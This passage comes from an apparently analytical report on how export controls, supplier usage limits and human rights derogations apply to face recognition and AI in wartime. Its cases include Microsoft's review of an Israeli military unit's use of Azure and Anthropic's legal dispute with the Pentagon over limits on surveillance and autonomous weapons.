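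American rules also apply for longer, because they cover transfers within a foreign country as well as exports. A police force that gave controlled software to its country's army might therefore need an American licence. The rules also seem to hold exporters to a stricter standard of knowledge. In the Cadence case, the authorities argued that the company had "reason to know" who its customer really was, which is a lower threshold than the positive knowledge that EU guidelines describe.

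But both military rules apply only to the countries they list. If the port city were in a country that neither rule lists, a takeover by that country's army would not trigger either one.

#### The 2024 proposals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed rules in July 2024 that would have fitted the port city's case closely. One would have required a licence to sell any item on the US control list to "foreign-security end users", meaning bodies with powers to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force. The definition expressly included municipal police. The requirement would have applied to countries under a US arms embargo, and to those that the United States embargoes on its own or considers sponsors of terrorism.

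The same proposal would have added face recognition to the control list, beside fingerprint systems and lie detectors. It would have exempted software that only detects people or objects, and software that unlocks a phone or a door. In the port city, the entry would have covered the face search add-on but not the basic platform, whether or not the cameras were visible. The bureau explained that there was "no longer any effective difference" between systems that need a person's active permission and those that can be used secretly. This directly challenges the EU's reliance on covertness, and the argument is persuasive because the same software can be used with permission or in secret.

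Of 22 comments on an earlier inquiry, 11 favoured controls on end uses and end users over lists of controlled products. Exporters argued that list entries for such common products would be too broad and soon out of date, and some pointed to harmless uses, such as in keyless cars. The bureau expected fewer than 200 licence applications a year from its whole proposal, which suggests that the burden would have been modest.

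A companion proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), dealt with armies, intelligence services and those who support them. It would have extended the rule on military end uses and users to everything subject to US export rules, for all the countries covered, according to a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, *BIS Proposed Rule Expands Scope of Military End Uses and Users* (2024).

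Neither proposal appears to have become law. Miller & Chevalier's review, which runs to the end of June 2026, mentions no final version of either. American companies can therefore still export face recognition without the licence the new entry would have required. Akin Gump's *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5* describes the EU's catch-all as one of the few areas where the EU controls items that the United States does not.

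The United States treats some analytical software as a military item. Its Munitions List covers software "specially designed for intelligence purposes" that analyses and produces information from the electromagnetic spectrum, for example from intercepted radio signals. The State Department added the reference to software in 2015 as a temporary measure and has extended it to August 2028, according to its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026). A commercial OSINT platform that reads public posts would probably fall outside this entry, because its makers also designed it for newsrooms and companies.

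### Objections

Human rights critics say that the EU's definition misses the tools that matter most. SIPRI points out that many of the most worrying uses of biometrics rely on visible cameras, and finds it hard to understand how such a system could be specially designed for covert surveillance. Defenders of the rules can reply that diverting the footage to an undisclosed purpose makes the surveillance covert. A commuter may accept a traffic camera without expecting an army to search its recordings for her brother. This reply works for the word "covert" but not for "specially designed", which refers to the maker's purpose and not to the army's later one. A face search service built on scraped photographs fits the definition better, because the people in the pictures do not know that anyone is searching for them. For openly sold analytics, a national entry under Article 9 is the more promising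 remedy.

Controls can be worded to cover remote services, and the United States has recently shown one way to do it. On 19 November 2026 it introduced a rule on advanced chips in data centres, to stop companies from using remote access to get round its limits on shipping chips to countries such as China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if a data centre starts providing such computing power after the export, and it gives existing providers 90 days to obtain a licence.

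A similar rule for face recognition would require a licence when an army takes over a police account. This rule would be harder to write than one for computing power, where regulators can set a threshold, because even a single face search can lead to a detention.

Export control has another limitation that has received less attention. It applies only when a product crosses a border with its supplier's consent, and in three of the four cases from recent wars, the military user did not get the product that way. The American military got Maven from suppliers at home, the Ukrainian military got Boryviter's tool at home too, and Russian intelligence hacked the Kyiv cameras. Only Clearview AI supplied a foreign government, one that Washington wanted to help.

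The Clearview case also best supports the fear that export controls would deny tools to a state defending itself. Ukraine had the service within weeks of the invasion, but EU law sets no common deadline for licence decisions, and Miller & Chevalier found that American licensing had slowed since the start of 2025. A cautious exporter might also refuse to sell to any army with past abuses, which would rule out many armies that have since been attacked.

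Supporters reply that the rules already allow for this. The EU's military catch-all applies only to embargoed destinations, and the American rules name Russia and Belarus but not Ukraine. A warning sign obliges a company to look more closely but does not oblige it to refuse. Governments can also issue general licences in advance that let any exporter supply certain countries on set conditions.

These answers deal with most of the problem of delay, but they depend on the exporting government favouring the right side. Licensing authorities weigh foreign policy as well as human rights, as the EU regulation requires. Trade can also influence the decision. In September 2025 the United States extended its end-user controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists, to stop listed firms from buying through subsidiaries. It suspended the rule within two months because of trade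 talks with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed it again, to 10 January 2027.

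## The case for limits set by the supplier

When the army takes over the control room in the port city, the company in Brno still has options that the Czech licensing authority lacks. It can withhold the next update, and if the police use the cloud version, it can close their account the same afternoon. Supporters of supplier limits want companies to use this power, and to write the conditions for using it into contracts before any dispute arises.

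Supporters argue that the supplier may know the tool's flaws better than its new user does. The company's engineers may have watched the face search fail on pictures taken from a steep angle, which the colonel who has just inherited it has not seen. Supporters also point to gaps in the law. Weapons reviews mostly don't cover checkpoints, nobody has to complete a HUDERIA assessment, and export controls don't apply because the army's takeover is not an export. A contract could cover all of this in one sentence, for example by forbidding anyone to detain a person on the basis of a face match alone.

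Companies also have their own responsibility to respect human rights under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles are not a treaty, and nobody can sue a company for breaching them. The responsibility goes beyond what national law requires, so an export licence is not enough to meet it. If a company causes or contributes to a harm, it should stop. If a customer causes the harm and the company is connected to it only through its product, the company should use its leverage to change what the customer does. If it has no leverage and cannot get any, it should consider ending the relationship.

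A company whose product is connected to a harm can start contributing to that harm without noticing. The Brno company sold a traffic system in peacetime, so at first only its product connects it to the detentions. If it then tunes the face search to work better with the army's list, after a UN body has described those detentions as arbitrary, it is probably contributing to them.

### Heightened due diligence, step by step

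In 2022 the UN Development Programme and a UN working group of experts published *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence for Business in Conflict-Affected Contexts*, a guide to the closer checks that companies should make in or near a war. It mainly expands ordinary due diligence to include a company's effect on the conflict as well as on people, because no business is neutral in a war, whatever its intentions.

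The Brno company would begin by analysing who is fighting and why, who holds power in the city, and what tends to set off violence. It might learn that a third of the residents speak the invader's language, and that the army's list of collaborators came from anonymous tips. Little of this can be learned from Brno, so the company needs to talk to local people without getting them into trouble.

It then identifies its effects on people and on the conflict. The effects on people, starting with wrongful detention, are much the same as in a HUDERIA assessment. The effects on the conflict are less obvious. Running face searches in response to tips rewards people for denouncing their neighbours, and a wave of arrests in one community may push some of its members towards the other side. The army's use of the cameras may also make the control room a lawful target, which would endanger people in the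 block of flats next door.

Next, the company acts on what it has found, and acts faster when the harm is more serious. It could switch off the function that imports new lists, refuse to train soldiers, or ask the Czech embassy to raise concerns about the detentions. Afterwards it checks whether fewer people are being wrongly detained, and reports what it did.

The company should also plan any withdrawal long before it needs to. Ambulance dispatchers may depend on the same traffic feed, and the company's local staff could face accusations of helping the enemy. The guide therefore advises giving reasonable notice and taking steps to reduce the harm of leaving. This is sensible advice for a mine or a bank, but riskier for a surveillance product, because notice also gives the army time to copy the data. A company may stay if leaving would do more harm, but it should be able to show what it is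 doing to reduce the abuse.

All this is a lot to ask of a company with thirty employees, and in most cases nobody requires it. The EU's 2024 directive on corporate due diligence does not require it either, because it does not cover what customers do with a product.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025) describes a joint investigation into an Israeli military surveillance agency, published in early August 2025 by the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The three outlets alleged that the agency had used Azure, Microsoft's ordinary commercial cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank.

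Microsoft had already reviewed the Israeli military's use of its products once. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI services to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. Those terms require customers to practise human oversight and prohibit uses that harm people unlawfully. The company acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or on government clouds that other companies supplied.

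After the August reports, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own accounts, internal documents and messages, but not the customer's files, because the company promises its customers privacy. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the reviewers had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled" specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services.

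Most of the relationship seems to have survived. Smith promised that cybersecurity work for Israel would continue, and in a statement carried by techyes, campaigners critical of Microsoft complained that the "vast majority" of the military contract was intact. The recordings may have survived too. The Guardian, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reported that the unit, known as Unit 8200, appeared to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of publication. It also cited intelligence sources who said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. The Israeli military and Amazon did not respond to the Guardian.

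The case is good evidence that a supplier can act about seven weeks after a credible allegation, without a court order or a new law. It is much weaker evidence that suppliers know how customers use their tools, because Microsoft's first review missed what the journalists found. Smith thanked the Guardian for using sources with information that Microsoft could not access.

### Anthropic's two limits

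Anthropic, which develops Claude, tried to keep its limits in place before any abuse had come to light. Its customer was the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The fullest record of their dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow Claude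 "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two limits on different grounds. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but argued that current models were not reliable enough for them. He opposed mass domestic surveillance even where it is legal, because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

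The weapons limit thus depends on the supplier's knowledge of its product, and could lapse as models improve. The surveillance limit depends on a judgement that the law is out of date. That judgement may well be right, but a software company has no special expertise in making it.

Both limits are narrow. The surveillance term covers only Americans, so it would not protect a family in Tehran or a displaced woman at a Ukrainian checkpoint. In the war with Iran, Claude suggested targets for officers to approve, and the weapons term might not prevent that. The UN Guiding Principles make no exception for foreigners. A company that followed them fully would have needed much broader terms, which the Pentagon would presumably have opposed even more strongly.

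#### The Pentagon's response

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

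He refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. The war with Iran began the following day.

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, which Anthropic challenged in two courts. The courts reached opposite results, partly because the laws define a supply chain risk differently.

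| | Federal district court, California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Date and result | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by 2–1 |
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
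| Motive | Anthropic was no saboteur | The law does not require a bad motive |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A hearing afterwards was enough |

The appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But the courts clearly disagree about why Hegseth acted. In California, Judge Rita Lin relied on evidence such as an email to Amodei from Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the risk memorandum. Michael wrote the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. It is hard to see why an official would write this to a company he believed might sabotage his systems.

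For now, Claude is excluded from defence work, but other parts of the government can still use it. Huamani (2026) explains in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against all business with Anthropic, while the appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar it from Defense Department work. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

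Neither case is over. The government's appeal against Lin's earlier injunction was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. In the other case, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse judged a rehearing likely on that date because the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

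### The case against a supplier's veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The underlying objection is serious, despite the insults that came with it. Voters can remove a president who uses surveillance badly, and Congress can change the law. They have no such control over a company's chief executive, who might next forbid something that most citizens want their army to do.

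Amodei conceded that the government makes military decisions and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The limit on autonomous weapons resembles a drone manufacturer's warning to an army not to fly in icy weather, which is not a veto. The surveillance limit is harder to defend this way, because the Pentagon could accept everything Anthropic knows about Claude and still disagree about what the law should permit.

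The Pentagon's term, "all lawful uses," is also open to objection because it leaves the limits to whatever the law and the department's own policy are at the time, and the department can rewrite its policy without asking Congress. A supplier that signs such a contract accepts future uses that neither side has thought of.

#### Withdrawal in the middle of a war

Many defence officials worry less about principle than about a tool that stops working. The appeals court's majority took this fear seriously, describing the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly and making military operations fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

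In a well-known precedent from Ukraine, Elon Musk refused an emergency request in September 2022 to turn on his Starlink satellite internet around Crimea, where Ukrainian forces wanted it for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk said that agreeing would have made his company complicit in a major act of war. His refusal meant that a businessman abroad had helped decide whether a country under invasion could carry out an attack. Ukraine also depends on Clearview's goodwill for face searches that it got for free.

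The evidence that Anthropic posed this danger is weak. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, and could not see the prompts, so its usage policy was only a written promise. Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but by the time of the ruling the government relied instead on the risk that the company might tamper with a future version. The appeals court found that risk sufficient, because the Pentagon will need new versions and Anthropic trains them.

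Two episodes added to the Pentagon's distrust. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic proposed that officials call it in real time when they needed an exception to one of its limits. The proposal was apparently meant as a concession, but an officer facing an incoming missile might not have time to call. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

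The two companies' experiences suggest that a supplier's power to enforce its limits also makes it a risk to military operations. Microsoft could enforce its terms because the service ran on its own machines, and any army that depends on such a service has good reason to worry about losing it. Anthropic had no way to cut off access, so it posed less danger to operations but could not have enforced its limits against a customer that ignored them.

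A contract could reduce the danger while keeping the limits. The supplier could promise never to cut off service during an operation and to continue it for a fixed period after any breach while the army finds a replacement. Anthropic offered something close to this when it promised to keep Claude available for as long as a handover required. But an abuse could then continue for months after the supplier discovered it.

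#### Competitors who accept the work

A refusal may also achieve little. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and by June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work.

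OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said its models would not direct autonomous weapons or carry out mass domestic surveillance. In the extracts it published, these limits largely refer to existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI said it would support them by running the models in its own cloud with its own safety systems. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". That seems too harsh if OpenAI really can block requests, since Anthropic could not. But a limit that follows Pentagon policy disappears when the policy changes, and OpenAI's ability to block requests brings back the fear that the tool could stop working.

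Opponents of supplier limits can argue that competitors will replace a company that refuses, or that its refusal gives unelected executives a veto, but it is difficult to argue both about the same company. If several companies can replace Claude within months, Anthropic never had much of a veto, because the government could have bought elsewhere. The worry about unelected executives becomes serious if nobody can replace Claude, since a refusal would then restrain the army.

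Companies could make a refusal more effective by acting together, but there is little evidence that they will. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in their personal capacities. The digital rights group EFF wrote to Google and Amazon about their human rights promises, and neither gave a substantive answer.

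### Is a supplier free to refuse?

Companies usually reply that nobody has to sell to an army, and even opponents of Anthropic accept this in principle. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) agrees that a company may decline the government's business but objects to a critical supplier reserving control over lawful military uses. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

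A supplier has this freedom before it signs a contract but quickly loses much of it afterwards. American government contracts commonly require the supplier to keep working during a dispute. Hegseth demanded up to six more months of service from a company he was calling a security threat, and Trump threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help.

Refusal can also be very expensive. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures, if reinstated, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A large company with many civilian customers might survive the designation, but a small maker of video analytics with one big defence contract would probably accept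 the demands.

Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the 1950 Defense Production Act, but it is the most obvious way to compel an American supplier. The Act lets the president require companies to accept orders he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before other work. This power clearly covers products that a company already sells. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

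It is much less clear that the president could use the Defense Production Act to change the terms of sale. Under the Commerce Department's rules for such orders, a company may reject one if the buyer will not meet its regular terms or wants something the company does not supply. Anthropic could argue that a Claude without limits is a different product. The government could answer that the limits exist only on paper, so it wants the same product with two promises deleted. An order to retrain a model to stop refusing certain requests would be harder to justify, because the company would have to make something new.

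Even in wartime, a president has limited power over a company unless a law grants it. President Truman seized steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, arguing that a strike would leave troops short of weapons. The Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

Suppliers in an invaded country have even less freedom to set limits. Ukraine's martial law legislation allows the state to use companies' capacity for defence and to take property it needs. The company in Brno could refuse the port city's army and expect, at worst, a lawsuit and a lost customer, but a local competitor with its engineers and servers in the city might have to hand over the system regardless of its contract.

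## How much human rights law remains when a state derogates

The martial law that lets Ukraine take over a company's servers also lets it restrict several human rights, including privacy. Anyone assessing face searches at a checkpoint can therefore expect the officer in charge to object that the government has suspended the right to privacy and that this leaves no standard for judging the searches.

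Face recognition, video analytics and OSINT platforms affect privacy more directly than most other rights. A state at war may restrict privacy much further than a state at peace, but derogation does not suspend the right. In 2022 Ukrainian judges asked whether their country's derogation had suspended parts of the European Convention on Human Rights. Lilian Apostol, a consultant, concluded in the Council of Europe's *Legal analysis of the derogation made by Ukraine under Article 15* (2022) that it had not. The rights still applied, though the state could restrict them more heavily. Judges had to check that the derogation was valid, and then that it justified the particular measure in front of them.

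### The conditions in the two treaties

The two most important treaties here are the European Convention on Human Rights, enforced by the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, monitored by the UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts. Article 15 of the Convention and Article 4 of the Covenant allow states to derogate on similar conditions.

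| | Article 15 of the Convention | Article 4 of the Covenant |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | War or another public emergency that threatens the life of the nation | A public emergency that threatens the life of the nation and that the state has officially proclaimed |
| Measures | Only what the situation strictly requires | Only what the situation strictly requires |
| Other obligations | No conflict with the state's other duties under international law | The same, and no discrimination solely on grounds of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin |
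| Notice | The state tells the Council of Europe's Secretary General what it is doing and why, and when it stops | The state immediately tells the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has derogated from and why, and when it stops |
| Rights that no state may suspend | Life, except for deaths from lawful acts of war; freedom from torture and inhuman treatment; freedom from slavery and servitude; no punishment without law | Life; freedom from torture, inhuman treatment and medical experiments without consent; freedom from slavery and servitude; no prison for failing to fulfil a contract; no punishment without law; recognition as a person before the law; freedom of thought, conscience and religion |

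Neither list of protected rights includes privacy or liberty, the two rights that a wrong match at a checkpoint is most likely to violate.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) is the fullest official guide to the Covenant's conditions, and is influential but not binding. The Committee expects a state to justify its emergency and then, separately, each measure it takes. Each measure must be strictly necessary in content, duration and geographic area. The Committee therefore considers that no right in the Covenant becomes entirely inapplicable, even after a valid derogation. For example, a ministry could not justify face searches in a quiet western town merely by citing the fighting in the east.

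The Committee also holds that states may never suspend some parts of the unlisted rights. A state may never detain people arbitrarily or in secret. It must treat detainees humanely and let them ask a court whether their detention is lawful. It must also provide an effective remedy for violations, though it may adjust how courts and complaints procedures work. Article 4 does not state these requirements, and a government could dispute them, particularly for prisoners of war, whom an army may hold without a court's approval until the fighting ends.

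Courts tend to defer to governments on whether an emergency exists and to examine the response more closely. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain derogated so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects whom it could not deport. In *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that there was an emergency, but ruled against the detentions because British suspects who posed a similar danger stayed free.

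A derogation may change privacy protections less than either side assumes. Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life, already allows interference that has a basis in law and is necessary for national security or public safety. A government with clear rules for its checkpoints might therefore defend face searches without derogating. Apostol reports that most scholars doubt whether derogation is needed, because human rights treaties leave room for emergencies. Derogation affects the right to liberty more, because Article 5 of the Convention permits detention only on a fixed list of grounds.

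The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has no equivalent derogation clause, but it allows limits on rights if they have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and are necessary and proportionate. The Charter's official explanations preserve an EU country's option to derogate from the Convention in wartime. But a police force preparing an Article 27 assessment under the AI Act probably could not leave out privacy just because its government had notified the Council of Europe of a derogation. This constraint matters less for armies, since the Act exempts military uses and the Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law.

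### Ukraine's notices

Ukraine first derogated in June 2015 because of the war in the east, sending the UN a parliamentary declaration (United Nations, *Ukraine*, 2015). A 2014 law let the authorities there hold terrorism suspects for up to 30 days with a prosecutor's consent and no court order. After the full-scale invasion, Ukraine replaced its earlier notices with a new derogation for martial law across the whole country.

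Ukraine shortened the list of rights it was derogating from, effective 4 April 2024, according to the Council of Europe's *Notification of Partial Withdrawal of Derogation* (2024). Ukraine's foreign ministry counted this as the twentieth notice since 2015, according to UNN's *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs clarifies statements about alleged partial derogation*.

The Government of Ukraine's *Revised notification* lists the new derogations. Under the European Convention and its protocols, Ukraine kept its derogations from the rights to private life, expression, assembly, property, education, free elections and free movement. It withdrew those on forced labour, religion, effective remedies, discrimination and the political activity of foreigners. Under the Covenant, it kept its derogations from five articles, including the one on privacy, and withdrew those from nine, including the one on liberty.

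Ukraine has not fully restored the rights to liberty and a remedy, because a separate derogation covers criminal procedure. The United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), a January notice, continues the derogation from the Convention's articles on liberty, fair trial, private life and remedies, and from the matching articles of the Covenant. For example, if a court cannot hold a preparatory hearing, a suspect's detention continues automatically for up to two months.

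The same notice shows that Ukrainian judges still review emergency rules during the war. In July 2024 the Constitutional Court struck down a similar provision, which had extended detention for up to two months when a court order expired and no court could consider renewing it. The derogation for criminal procedure describes powers over people in criminal cases, so it does not obviously cover a man whom soldiers hold at a checkpoint without opening a case against him.

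Ukraine extends martial law 90 days at a time. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (2026) records extensions from 3 February and 4 May 2026, and another followed on 2 August. *Рада продовжила воєнний стан та мобілізацію ще на 90 днів* (Костенко, 2026) reports that parliament approved the latest extension on 26 October and that it runs to 29 January 2027. Martial law will have lasted almost five years by then.

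The renewal notices contain very little. The August notice, in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2026), cites the president's decree and the law approving it, but lists no rights or measures. The Human Rights Committee asks for full information about the measures and a clear explanation of the reasons. Ukraine's April 2024 notice partly provides this, but the renewals do not show whether anyone has reconsidered the list since.

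Other states may also learn about a renewal late. For the period that began on 4 May, the United Nations circulated the notice on 4 August, two days after the period had ended. The Council of Europe had issued its own copy in May, so this delay probably did little harm.

### Does a general notice cover a face search?

Three of the measures in the April 2024 notice are relevant to surveillance. The military command may inspect belongings, vehicles, baggage, offices and homes. It may control entry and exit and restrict the movement of people and vehicles. It may also impose a curfew, with passes for those who need to be out. Video analytics could help enforce a curfew, and face recognition could help check who holds a pass. According to the notice, martial law may also restrict the constitutional guarantees of private life and of the secrecy of letters and telephone calls.

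However, the notice does not mention face recognition, biometric databases or social media monitoring. A government lawyer could reply that the list of measures is only illustrative, and that comparing a man's face with some photographs is less intrusive than emptying his suitcase in front of a queue. This is a reasonable argument about the few seconds at the checkpoint. But the suitcase search ends there, whereas a face search may leave a record and can lead to his old photographs, friends and political opinions.

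A state uses a derogation notice to inform other states about restrictions that its domestic law permits. The notice does not grant any power, so the power to run a face search has to come from domestic law.

*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, is the leading judgment on what such a law should contain. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained protester. Police found pictures of the protest on Telegram, apparently used face recognition to identify him, and some days later used live face recognition to find and arrest him in the metro. A court fined him for failing to notify the authorities of his protest. Critics of wartime use worry about the same combination of public posts, camera footage and face recognition.

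The judges found violations of Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. They called for detailed rules on the scope and use of face recognition and strong safeguards against abuse, especially for live searches. According to the case summary *Glukhin v. Russia*, Russian law did not limit when police could use the technology, for what purposes, or against whom. The judges doubted that such a law was good enough, but they decided the case mainly on necessity, finding no "pressing social need" to use such an intrusive method against a peaceful protester.

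Cocito (2024) stresses that the ruling in *Glukhin v. Russia* does not make face recognition incompatible with fundamental rights as such. Finding an infiltrator who may be carrying a bomb is a far better reason to use it than finding a protester with a cardboard figure, as in *Glukhin*. War therefore makes it much easier to show that face recognition is necessary, but does much less to justify having no written rules for it. Ukrainian courts should know the standard, because the Ukrainian Judiciary has published a summary of the judgment.

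*Glukhin* may not apply in full at a Ukrainian checkpoint, because Russia had not derogated and the Strasbourg court does not appear to have ruled on face recognition by a state that had derogated from Article 8. A derogation might well excuse thinner safeguards, such as approval by an officer instead of a judge, or a delay in telling people about a search. But a derogation notice that never mentions face recognition seems much less likely to be able to replace the rules altogether.

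### What the Strasbourg court requires during fighting

The Court has had to decide how human rights law fits with the law of war even where the state had not derogated. *Hassan v United Kingdom* (2014) arose from a British operation in Iraq in April 2003. Soldiers went to arrest a senior member of the Baath party, but found his brother, Tarek Hassan, and took him to a detention camp instead. After questioning him, they concluded that he was a civilian who posed no threat, and they appear to have released him after little more than a week.

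Article 5 does not list wartime internment among its grounds for detention, but the judges ruled for Britain. They interpreted Article 5 to allow internment in wars between states because the Geneva Conventions do. They said the detention must comply with the law of war and not be arbitrary, and that an impartial body should review a civilian's internment soon after it begins and regularly after that. If soldiers intern someone because of a face match, that body needs to know about the match to judge whether the reason was good.

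The Court has had more difficulty with attacks than with detention. In *Georgia v Russia (II)* (2021), on the five-day war of 2008, the judges held that Russia did not have jurisdiction over people affected by its bombing and shelling during the active fighting, because neither side had effective control amid the chaos. Russia was still responsible for its treatment of detainees and for the areas it occupied after the ceasefire. The decision left a large gap, since an army's duties under the Convention were weakest when it was most likely to kill people. Strasbourg Observers (2025), a blog about the Court, notes that the decision was widely criticised.

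The European Court of Human Rights narrowed the gap considerably in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025). It held Russia responsible for military attacks across Ukraine between 2014 and September 2022, when Russia stopped being a party to the Convention. The judges distinguished these extensive, strategically planned attacks from the chaos of the earlier case. This reasoning could matter for AI-assisted targeting. An army that spends weeks building a target list from posts and camera feeds would struggle to describe the resulting strikes as chaos, although the Court has not ruled on such a case.

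The judges also said that the law of war never applies "to the complete exclusion" of Convention rights during a conflict, and they use it to interpret those rights. But they accepted that the two might sometimes conflict so directly that a state would need to derogate to rely on the law of war. Killing enemy soldiers is the obvious example, because Article 2, on the right to life, makes no exception for it unless a state derogates.

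The part of the judgment most similar to the checkpoint case concerns "filtration", Russia's screening of Ukrainian civilians in occupied territory. A UN human rights official told the Security Council in September 2022 that filtration could involve searching people's bodies, interrogating them, inspecting their phones and taking their photographs and fingerprints. At the same meeting, Russia's ambassador called looking for enemy fighters among civilians "normal practice for any army around the world". The European Court of Human Rights (2025), in its press release on the judgment, described the checks as invasive and abusive, and found that filtration had breached Article 8.

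The ambassador was right that many armies screen civilians. The Court did not forbid this, but it applied the same data protection principles as in *Glukhin*, including clear rules on storage, access and deletion. It also held that a broad power under the law of occupation is not enough by itself, because domestic law must turn it into specific provisions and guidance. Ukraine is not an occupier on its own territory, so this ruling does not directly settle the status of its checkpoints. Still, a general power to inspect people's belongings under martial law looks no more specific than the one the Court found insufficient.

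These judgments help only people whom the Convention protects. Russia did not take part in the final stage of the 2025 case and has left the Convention. The United States, Israel and Iran never belonged to it. All four are parties to the Covenant, but the Human Rights Committee cannot enforce its views, and the United States has long denied that the Covenant applies to what it does abroad. Someone bringing a human rights claim over the Minab strike would therefore have to overcome an objection about jurisdiction before anyone considered the targeting.

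### What an assessor still has to ask

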